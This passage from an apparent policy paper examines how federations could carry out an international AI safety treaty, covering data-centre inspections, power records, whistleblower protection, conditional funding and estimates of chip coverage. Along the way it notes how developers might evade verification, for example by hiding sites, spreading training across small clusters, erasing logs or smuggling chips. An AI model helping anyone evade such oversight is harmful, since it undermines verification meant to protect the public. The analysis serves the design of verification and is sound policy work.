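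| Power records | Records from utilities, some owned by cities | Records from utilities, many owned by provinces |
| Site visits | Nothing legally; local police are useful for traffic and protests | Nothing legally, but a provincial challenge to the statute is more likely |
| Cameras, sensors and devices on cables | Sometimes building or electrical permits, unless federal law overrides them | Sometimes building or electrical permits, unless federal law overrides them |
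| Interviews and whistleblowers | Relief from state contract and trade-secret claims, which Congress could provide | Provincial employment and contract law, unless Parliament can override it |

Power records are probably the most useful information that states and provinces hold. A site with 10,000 H100 chips needs roughly 14 megawatts, which a utility would notice. A cluster of 16 chips needs about 20 kilowatts, which would not stand out among small businesses. Some data centres also generate their own electricity with gas turbines and may barely appear in a utility's records. In the United States, those turbines generally need air pollution permits, which state agencies usually issue, so the state may still have a record of the site.

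Congress could order private utilities to hand over their records. A rule that covered city-owned utilities on the same terms would probably be constitutional under *Reno v. Condon*.

Whistleblowers could be just as valuable, because large AI projects involve many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini models, excluding most data-centre staff. They warn that the number of potential witnesses could fall as AI does more of the engineering.

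American and Canadian laws protect some employees who report violations, but may not protect those who speak to international inspectors. A 2016 US federal statute shields employees from trade-secret lawsuits if they report a suspected crime or other violation in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer. It does not mention foreign inspectors. Canada's Criminal Code bars employers from punishing staff who report offences to law enforcement, which probably does not cover an international agency either. Each country could fill this gap with a national statute that extends protection to employees who report to the agency's inspectors. Otherwise, an engineer who spoke to them could be sued under state or provincial law for breaking a confidentiality agreement.

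### An AI inspection in Texas

Suppose Congress has implemented an AI safety agreement by copying the 1998 chemical weapons act almost word for word, with new definitions. A company has declared a data centre near Abilene with 20,000 advanced chips. Another party to the agreement suspects that the company has started a training run without approval and asks for a challenge inspection.

The international agency notifies the State Department, and federal officials notify the company. If the company refuses to consent, the government must show a federal judge probable cause. The suspicion may rest on an intercepted message that the requesting country does not want to reveal, yet the act requires the US government to give the judge that country's evidence or reasons. An AI statute could avoid this problem for declared sites by treating short-notice visits as routine, so that the government would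 need only an administrative warrant. For an undeclared warehouse, the probable cause requirement would be difficult to avoid because the Constitution protects against unreasonable searches.

Once the judge signs the warrant, the FBI and US marshals can open the gate. They do not need the county sheriff's help, and *Printz* suggests they could not compel it. If the company asks a Texas court to stop the inspection, federal officials can move the case to federal court, since state judges cannot block federal officers from carrying out their duties. The state delay in the locked-gate example is therefore unlikely in the United States if Congress has passed a statute and the president wants the inspection to go ahead.

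The inspection procedure itself could still cause delay. In a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors may have to wait up to 108 hours after arriving in the country before they can enter the disputed area. Chemicals can leave traces that last much longer than that, but a company could copy a model elsewhere and erase its logs in far less time. An AI statute would therefore need an order to preserve records that takes effect with the first notice of an inspection.

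Some protections in the chemical act would defeat the purpose of inspecting a data centre. The act puts research and personnel data off limits unless the convention requires them, and the handbook suggests logging off computers. But AI inspectors would need the computer logs, the training code and the names of the staff who ran it. The company would reasonably fear that an inspection could reveal its methods to a foreign rival, so proposals such as Harack and colleagues' trusted data centre are important.

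State law would matter more if inspectors stayed for long periods. In 2025 Texas restricted property purchases, and leases of a year or more, by organisations and many individuals linked to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Under the MIRI draft, Chinese inspectors would approve training runs on site, so they would probably need long-term offices or housing nearby. Congress could override the Texas law for inspectors in the implementing statute, but its drafters would have to anticipate the conflict. Inspectors from neutral countries would avoid the problem.

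### The same inspection in Alberta

If the data centre were outside Calgary, Canadian law would make the entry itself easier, because federal inspectors can often enter business premises without a warrant when they are enforcing a regulatory statute. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld inspections of that kind at workplaces in 1994. If the owner blocked entry, a judge could issue a warrant. Parliament could authorize the Federal Court to issue these warrants, as it has for searches in competition cases, so that the government would not have to go to a provincially appointed judge. The federal police, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, could escort the inspectors. They also provide local policing in much of rural Alberta under contract with the province.

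The main risk is again a constitutional challenge to the statute, which the Alberta government would probably support. Canadian courts rarely suspend a law before deciding whether it is valid, so the inspection could probably go ahead while the case continued.

Alberta could also tell its own agencies not to help. Its 2022 Sovereignty Act lets the legislature ask the provincial cabinet to resist federal measures that legislators consider unconstitutional or harmful. In December 2024 the legislature used the act against a planned federal cap on oil and gas emissions. It proposed, among other measures, keeping federal officials out of oil and gas facilities and treating emissions data as the province's property. The federal government agreed in 2025 not to proceed with the cap, so no court had to decide whether Alberta's measures were lawful.

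The same tactics against AI inspectors would almost certainly fail in court if the federal statute were valid, since valid federal law prevails over conflicting provincial law. They could still cause delays. Alberta's electricity grid operator, for example, knows which data centres have applied for large connections, and federal officials might need a court order to get that information. A Texas governor could similarly obstruct access to public records but would have a much weaker constitutional argument than Alberta against the inspection itself.

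### Remote checks and federal control of chips

A national government might avoid most of these disputes by checking compliance from a distance, which would not require permission from a state or province. Federal customs officers could record every imported chip, and other officials could use satellite images to look for large buildings with unusual cooling equipment. Future chips could also transmit their location and workload.

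Governments and researchers already have several ways to check where exported chips are. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes two methods as relatively established, remote video inspections and walkthroughs that an auditor directs by video. It also describes a new idea, asking a customer at short notice to send back particular chips, which would show whether the customer still had them. A company in Calgary could respond to such a request without an inspector entering its building. The paper is mainly about export enforcement, but it suggests that the same methods could later support international agreements.

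Federal control of the chip trade is incomplete. In the 2025 fiscal year American officials carried out 1,840 checks on exported goods in 73 countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress*. Even so, in March 2026 prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. The federal government has long policed exports, but it has no comparable system for chips resold from one Texas company to another. Many chips were also already in use before any agreement could require a register.

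Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and searches for undeclared sites as supplements, because a developer could hide a data centre underground, underwater or in a building that looks like something else. Developers can also spread training across many smaller sites. Harack and colleagues assume that this will become practical with little loss of efficiency, which would make small data centres matter as much as large ones. Even a perfect image of a known data centre would not show whether its chips were training a model or answering customers' questions.

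Monitoring devices could collect information remotely, but somebody has to install them, check them for tampering and replace them when they fail. Remote methods reduce the number of visits and help inspectors choose where to go, but inspectors still need physical access to sites. How much local help they would need depends on how small a computing cluster the agreement covers.

*Treaty-Following AI* suggests reducing the need for intrusive monitoring by building AI agents that refuse instructions that would breach a chosen treaty. A government's agents could then refuse to help start a prohibited training run in any state or province. Other countries would still have to confirm that the government was using these agents and had not removed the restriction, and a private developer in an unregistered warehouse could use an agent without it.

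## Ways to write and carry out an AI agreement in federations

Inspectors can enter private chemical plants in Texas because Congress passed a statute that lets them in. Governments negotiating an AI agreement would have to decide how each federation will provide that kind of legal access, and how much allowance to make for a state or province that refuses. Published drafts offer little help. The MIRI draft requires each party to enforce the agreement's rules on everyone within its jurisdiction, and it has no federal clause. Most of the suggestions below are therefore inferences from older treaties and laws, not published proposals for AI.

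### Options inside a federation

The table compares seven ways for a federation to carry out an AI agreement. A government can combine them, for example by passing a national statute that also pays states to help.

| Option | How it works | Main legal limit | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent before ratification | Units approve the text before the country joins | Binding in Belgium and firm practice in Germany, but no legal force in the United States or Australia | One unit can delay the whole country |
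| Laws before ratification | The country joins once its statutes are ready | None | Each country may wait for the others to go first |
| One national statute | National officials enforce one law everywhere | The provinces' powers in Canada; the Länder's role in Germany | One government gains a great deal of power |
| National minimum standard | Units may set stricter rules | Needs the same national power as a full statute | Companies face different rules in each unit |
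| National fallback | National officials take over where a unit fails to act | Also needs national power over the subject | The takeover may come too late |
| Uniform unit laws | Every unit passes the same text | Nobody can compel a legislature to vote for it | Units change the text or never pass it |
| Conditional funding | Units that pass the law receive national money | In the United States, a ban on coercion | A unit that profits from data centres can refuse the money |

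A federation that needs its units' consent can limit the delay by settling the procedure early. For example, a government could count a province's silence after 90 days as consent, so that no province could block the agreement by never scheduling a vote. A province that never voted would feel less committed, though, and its officials might do little to help. Negotiators could also discuss federal questions sooner. The Hague Conference on Private International Law (HCCH) noted in 2001 that its members often formed a committee on these questions only at the final diplomatic conference. Because it was drafting a securities convention on a tight schedule, it proposed consulting governments before the next drafting meeting. Negotiators of an AI agreement would probably also have a tight schedule.

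Passing laws before ratification avoids Canada's position after 1937, when treaties bound the country but Parliament could not carry them out. However, a law passed early may have nothing to implement if the treaty never takes effect. In 1998 Australia passed a law to implement the treaty banning nuclear tests, but set it to start only when the treaty entered into force. The treaty never has, so Parliament had to amend the law in 2003 before its ban on nuclear explosions could take effect. An AI law could avoid this by letting the government choose the starting date. Developers would complain, with some reason, if they had to obey limits that their foreign rivals did not yet face, so the government could start the reporting duties first and delay the limits on training until the treaty applied.

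One national statute is the most reliable option where the constitution allows it, but it gives one government a lot of power over companies and researchers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse their draft's rules on monitoring training runs and tracking researchers. They respond that without an agreement, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence, and they suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and multilateral controls as safeguards. A federation could add another safeguard to its statute by letting a state's attorney general see what the national agency does at sites in that state and sue if the agency exceeds its powers. Companies and foreign inspectors would probably object that this exposes secrets to more people.

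A national minimum standard would let California keep its own reporting law and make it stricter. But states should not be free to add rules on every subject. If a state made companies publish inspectors' findings, the findings could expose trade secrets or help someone planning to cheat. The statute could therefore set a minimum for safety duties and a single national rule on confidentiality.

A fallback is useful only if the national agency has the staff to step in. In 1987 California's governor ended the state's workplace safety inspections of private companies, and the federal safety agency did them until 1989, after voters had restored the state programme. That agency already had rules and inspectors in other states. A new AI agency would need spare inspectors from the start, even if most states ran good programmes. It should also be able to enter a site as soon as a state misses an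 inspection, and leave any dispute about the state's programme until later.

Federal units vary widely in how quickly they can pass uniform laws. In July 2008 Australia's national, state and territory governments agreed to adopt a model workplace safety law. New South Wales and Queensland had it in force by January 2012, but Western Australia took until March 2022 and Victoria kept its own act. In Germany, the premiers of the 16 Länder agreed on a new media regulation treaty among their states in December 2019, and it took effect in November 2020. The premiers had settled the text, so each parliament could only accept or reject it. American legislatures can amend a uniform law before passing it, as Idaho did with the child support law.

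In Canada, a few willing provinces could begin carrying out an agreement together. Whittington and colleagues report that constituent units within a region are already sharing expertise and resources on AI. Two or three provinces could share one team of inspectors, which would help a province that could not recruit its own.

### The limits on conditional funding

Congress may not order the states to act, but it may pay them to. The leading precedent concerns the drinking age. In the 1980s South Dakota let 19-year-olds buy beer with up to 3.2% alcohol, while Congress wanted a national drinking age of 21. The Bill of Rights Institute's *South Dakota v. Dole* recounts that in 1984 Congress decided to withhold 5% of highway money from states that kept a lower age. South Dakota sued, partly because the 21st Amendment gives the states power over alcohol.

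In 1987 the Supreme Court ruled against South Dakota by seven votes to two. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that a grant must serve the general welfare and that its conditions must be clear, so that states know what they are accepting. The conditions must also relate to the purpose of the money, as the drinking age relates to road safety, and must not induce a state to violate the Constitution. According to *South Dakota v. Dole*, an essay on the ruling, the Court could cite no earlier case in which it had struck down a grant on that last ground.

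Congress also may not offer an incentive so coercive that "pressure turns into compulsion", a phrase quoted in Teaching American History's *South Dakota v. Dole*. The money at stake in that case was less than half of one percent of South Dakota's budget, and the Court saw no compulsion. By 1988 every state had a drinking age of 21.

In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the Court found that Congress had gone too far in pressing states to expand Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. Under the Affordable Care Act of 2010, a state that refused to extend Medicaid to many more adults could lose all its federal Medicaid money, which made up more than 10% of the average state's budget. Seven justices considered this coercive, according to PolicyRisk, and Chief Justice John Roberts called the threat "a gun to the head". The federal government could still offer new money for the expansion.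 It now pays 90% of the cost, but ten states, including Texas and Florida, have not accepted.

The Court has not said where the limit lies between these two cases. Idaho stood to lose $46 million over child support, about 1.5% of its general fund, so that threat was much closer to the one over the drinking age. In 2000 a federal appeals court rejected Kansas's claim that a similar threat, to about $130 million for child support and welfare, was coercive.

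A new grant for state AI inspectors would easily meet these tests if Congress stated the conditions from the start. Threatening to withhold existing funds, as President Trump's December 2025 order did with broadband grants, would be riskier. States could argue that Congress never attached conditions about AI laws to that money, and that broadband has little to do with AI regulation. Courts blocked a 2017 order threatening to cut funding for cities that limited cooperation with immigration officers, partly because only Congress could impose such a condition.

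The rule against inducing unconstitutional conduct could matter for restrictions on research. If a ban on publishing certain AI research violated free speech, Congress could not instead pay state universities to censor their staff.

Money would also have little effect on the states that matter most. Suppose Congress offered each state $20 million a year to inspect small clusters. A state with few data centres might accept, but the offer would do little to persuade a state that expected billions of dollars of investment from developers who disliked inspections.

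Other federations have different rules on conditional grants. Section 96 of Australia's constitution lets the national Parliament make grants to states "on such terms and conditions as the Parliament thinks fit", and the High Court has read this power very broadly. In 1984, Canada's Parliament began withholding health funding from provinces that let doctors charge patients extra, and all the provinces had ended the practice by 1987. Germany's Basic Law allows federal grants to the Länder only for certain purposes, and the federal government needed a constitutional amendment in 2019 before it could fund digital equipment in schools nationwide. It would therefore be easier for Australia than for Germany to pay its states to inspect AI sites.

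### Core and secondary duties in the treaty

The treaty could treat duties differently according to how much harm one uncovered province could do. The limit on training, the register of large clusters and the admission of inspectors should have no federal clause, because a single gap could defeat their purpose. A narrow federal clause could apply to duties that still help when coverage is incomplete, such as independent audits, research on safety testing, and changes to the employment law that protects whistleblowers.

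The narrow clause should be tighter than the one in the Council of Europe's AI convention. A federation using it should have to name the units and duties it is leaving out, and cite the constitutional rule or court judgment that prevents it from acting. The reservation could also expire after three years unless the other parties renewed it, which would match the MIRI draft's three-yearly review conferences. A panel of lawyers from other countries could settle disputes over what the constitution requires, but a federation would resist this, so the panel might have to accept a ruling by the country's highest court.

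Without a clause for the core duties, Canada might stay out altogether, as the Dutch delegate in 1950 feared federations would. The MIRI draft discourages this in Article VI, under which parties would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the agreement. A province that hoped for data centres would therefore have a strong reason to want Canada to join. This pressure would work well on Canada and Australia, which import their advanced chips, but poorly on the United States, whose companies design most such chips.

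If negotiators allowed a federation to leave out a province, such as Alberta, and banned chip sales there, the MIRI draft's requirement that domestic chip transfers be approved would make it harder to send chips from Toronto to Calgary. A company could still smuggle them by road, but it would have to explain why they were missing from the site in Toronto.

Some of the detail could go in a separate document for each federation. Scher and colleagues point out that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty left inspection procedures to agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency. An AI agency could likewise agree with Canada on which office gives inspectors access to a site in Alberta, who supplies electricity records and what happens if a provincial court intervenes. But powerful countries might use these documents to negotiate easier terms.

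### Reports, contacts and deadlines

The agreement could also require each federation to report separately on each state or province, as the ILO does for conventions that a federation has not ratified. The chip register in the MIRI draft already includes each cluster's location, so the agency could sort it by province with almost no extra work. The report would add the number of inspectors in each province, the laws in force, and any inspections that failed. A dishonest developer could use a public list of provinces without inspectors to choose where to build, so the agency should publish the laws and keep the staffing figures confidential.

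Each party would need one national office to deal with the international agency. In the United States, one candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as the US AI Safety Institute has been called since June 2025. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose risk management framework for AI is voluntary. Congress would have to give the centre new powers, because the MIRI draft allows only 36 hours to acknowledge another party's concern, and inspectors must have access within 24 hours once the agency's council calls for a challenge inspection. An office that first had to ask a state for information would often miss those deadlines, so it should be able to demand records directly from companies and electricity suppliers.

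Separate offices in each province work well enough for child abduction cases, because each case concerns one family. An AI inspection could involve a company with sites in several provinces, so foreign governments would need one office that could speak for all those provinces.

The deadline for national laws is harder to set. One approach is to let a country join only after it has certified that its laws are in force and sent the other parties the texts. Scher and colleagues mention another, in which a country would declare all its data centres with more than 100,000 chips within 10 days and those with more than 10,000 within the next 30. Federations could extend this by having the national government handle the largest sites first and giving states and provinces more time to find small clusters in universities and businesses. Scher and colleagues warn that a staged schedule gives governments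 more opportunity to hide chips. This is a serious objection for small clusters, which are easy to move, so sellers should have to submit their sales records on the first day.

Deadlines would also have to come with practical help. Whittington and colleagues observe that European federations have a broad template in the EU's AI Act but limited guidance on applying it with scarce resources. An AI agreement could provide model statutes, training for inspectors and a shared laboratory, so that a small Australian state would not have to design its own inspection system.

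### When a province breaks the agreement

The MIRI draft treats each party as a single actor. If Alberta let a developer train a prohibited model, the agreement's council could require more monitoring in Canada, call for sanctions or make Canada give up AI hardware. As a last resort, other parties could sabotage, seize or destroy the equipment. The draft does not distinguish between a national government that approved the training run and one that was trying to stop it.

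A fairer procedure would first target the site and the province. The other parties could halt chip shipments to Alberta and station inspectors at all its large data centres while the federal government went to court. They would act against Canada as a whole only if it failed to use every legal power it had, a test close to the one in *LaGrand*.

Other countries might suspect a national government of using a province's refusal as an excuse, so the federation should have to show which orders it issued and which courts it asked for help. Any leeway must not let the training run continue, because a site with 100,000 H100 chips could pass California's threshold during a two-week legal dispute. The draft requires a party to halt a prohibited run when it discovers one. A federation could reasonably have two weeks to change a law but only hours to switch off the chips, so its statute should let national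 officials order the shutdown without waiting for a province.

### Four federations join one treaty

Suppose the United States, Canada, Germany and Australia sign a treaty that requires developers to report training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP and large data centres to admit inspectors within 24 hours. Each country could pass one national statute, wait until every state or province has passed its own law, or join only for the states or provinces that are ready.

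Past laws give a rough idea of how long each approach would take. All four countries signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993 and implemented it through national statutes. For laws passed by the units, the table uses the Hague convention on child support for the United States, the Hague convention on child abduction for Canada, the media treaty among the Länder for Germany, and the model workplace safety law for Australia. The table counts months from signature, or from the governments' agreement on a shared text.

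| Country | One national statute | Every unit passes its own law | Some units are ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 69 | 109 | 90 (28 states) |
| Canada | 32 | 75 | 37 (four provinces) |
| Germany | 19 | 11 | 11 (all Länder) |
| Australia | 16 | 164, without Victoria | 42 (two states) |

A national statute was the fastest method everywhere except in Germany, but the American statute for the Chemical Weapons Convention took almost six years. Most of that time passed before the Senate approved the convention. The United States also used a federal statute to carry out the child abduction convention, which took effect there six and a half years after signature. State legislatures had no vote on either convention, so the delays came from the federal government.

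A determined government can move much faster. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere entered into force 66 days after the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed it, but it restricted the governments' own weapons and did not require a new inspection law for private companies. A serious AI accident might shorten all the times in the table, and a court challenge could lengthen Canada's.

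The chip numbers in the rest of this example are hypothetical. Suppose the four countries have AI chips equivalent to 20 million H100s: 18 million in the United States, 800,000 in Canada, 700,000 in Germany and 500,000 in Australia. If each country joined when its national statute was ready, the treaty would cover 2.5% of the chips after 16 months, 6% after 19 months and 10% after 32 months. Coverage would then stay at 10% for about three more years, until Congress acted.

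The next table shows the share of the four countries' chips that the treaty would eventually cover if one state or province refused to cooperate and all the others accepted it.

| Unit that refuses | Its chips (hypothetical) | One national statute | Every unit must pass a law first | Countries join for willing units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 3,600,000 | 100% | 10% | 82% |
| New South Wales | 300,000 | 100% | 97.5% | 98.5% |
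| Hesse | 280,000 | 100% | 96.5% | 98.6% |
| Alberta | 200,000 | 100% | 96% | 99% |

Waiting for every state or province to agree gives the worst result because one refusal keeps the whole country out. If Texas refuses, the treaty covers none of the 18 million American chips, although Texas has only a fifth of them.

The coverage figures for national statutes depend on court rulings and on Germany's ratification procedure. If the Supreme Court of Canada struck down the Canadian statute, coverage would fall to 96%, because federal officials could not enforce it in any province. In Germany, Hesse could hold up ratification under the Lindau Agreement if the treaty's duties fell within the Länder's exclusive powers.

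If Canada joined only for its willing provinces and Alberta refused, the treaty would still cover 99% of the four countries' chips, almost as many as under a national statute. But on the MIRI draft's assumptions, Alberta's 200,000 chips could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about six days. If the four countries doubled their chips and developers put a tenth of the new ones in Alberta to avoid inspections, the treaty would still cover 94.5%, but Alberta's chips could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 13 hours.

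Negotiators should therefore focus less on the percentage of chips covered than on the largest training run a developer could finish in an uncovered province. In this example, Alberta's original 200,000 chips could perform about 5×10²⁶ FLOP in a month, around fifty times the treaty's reporting threshold.
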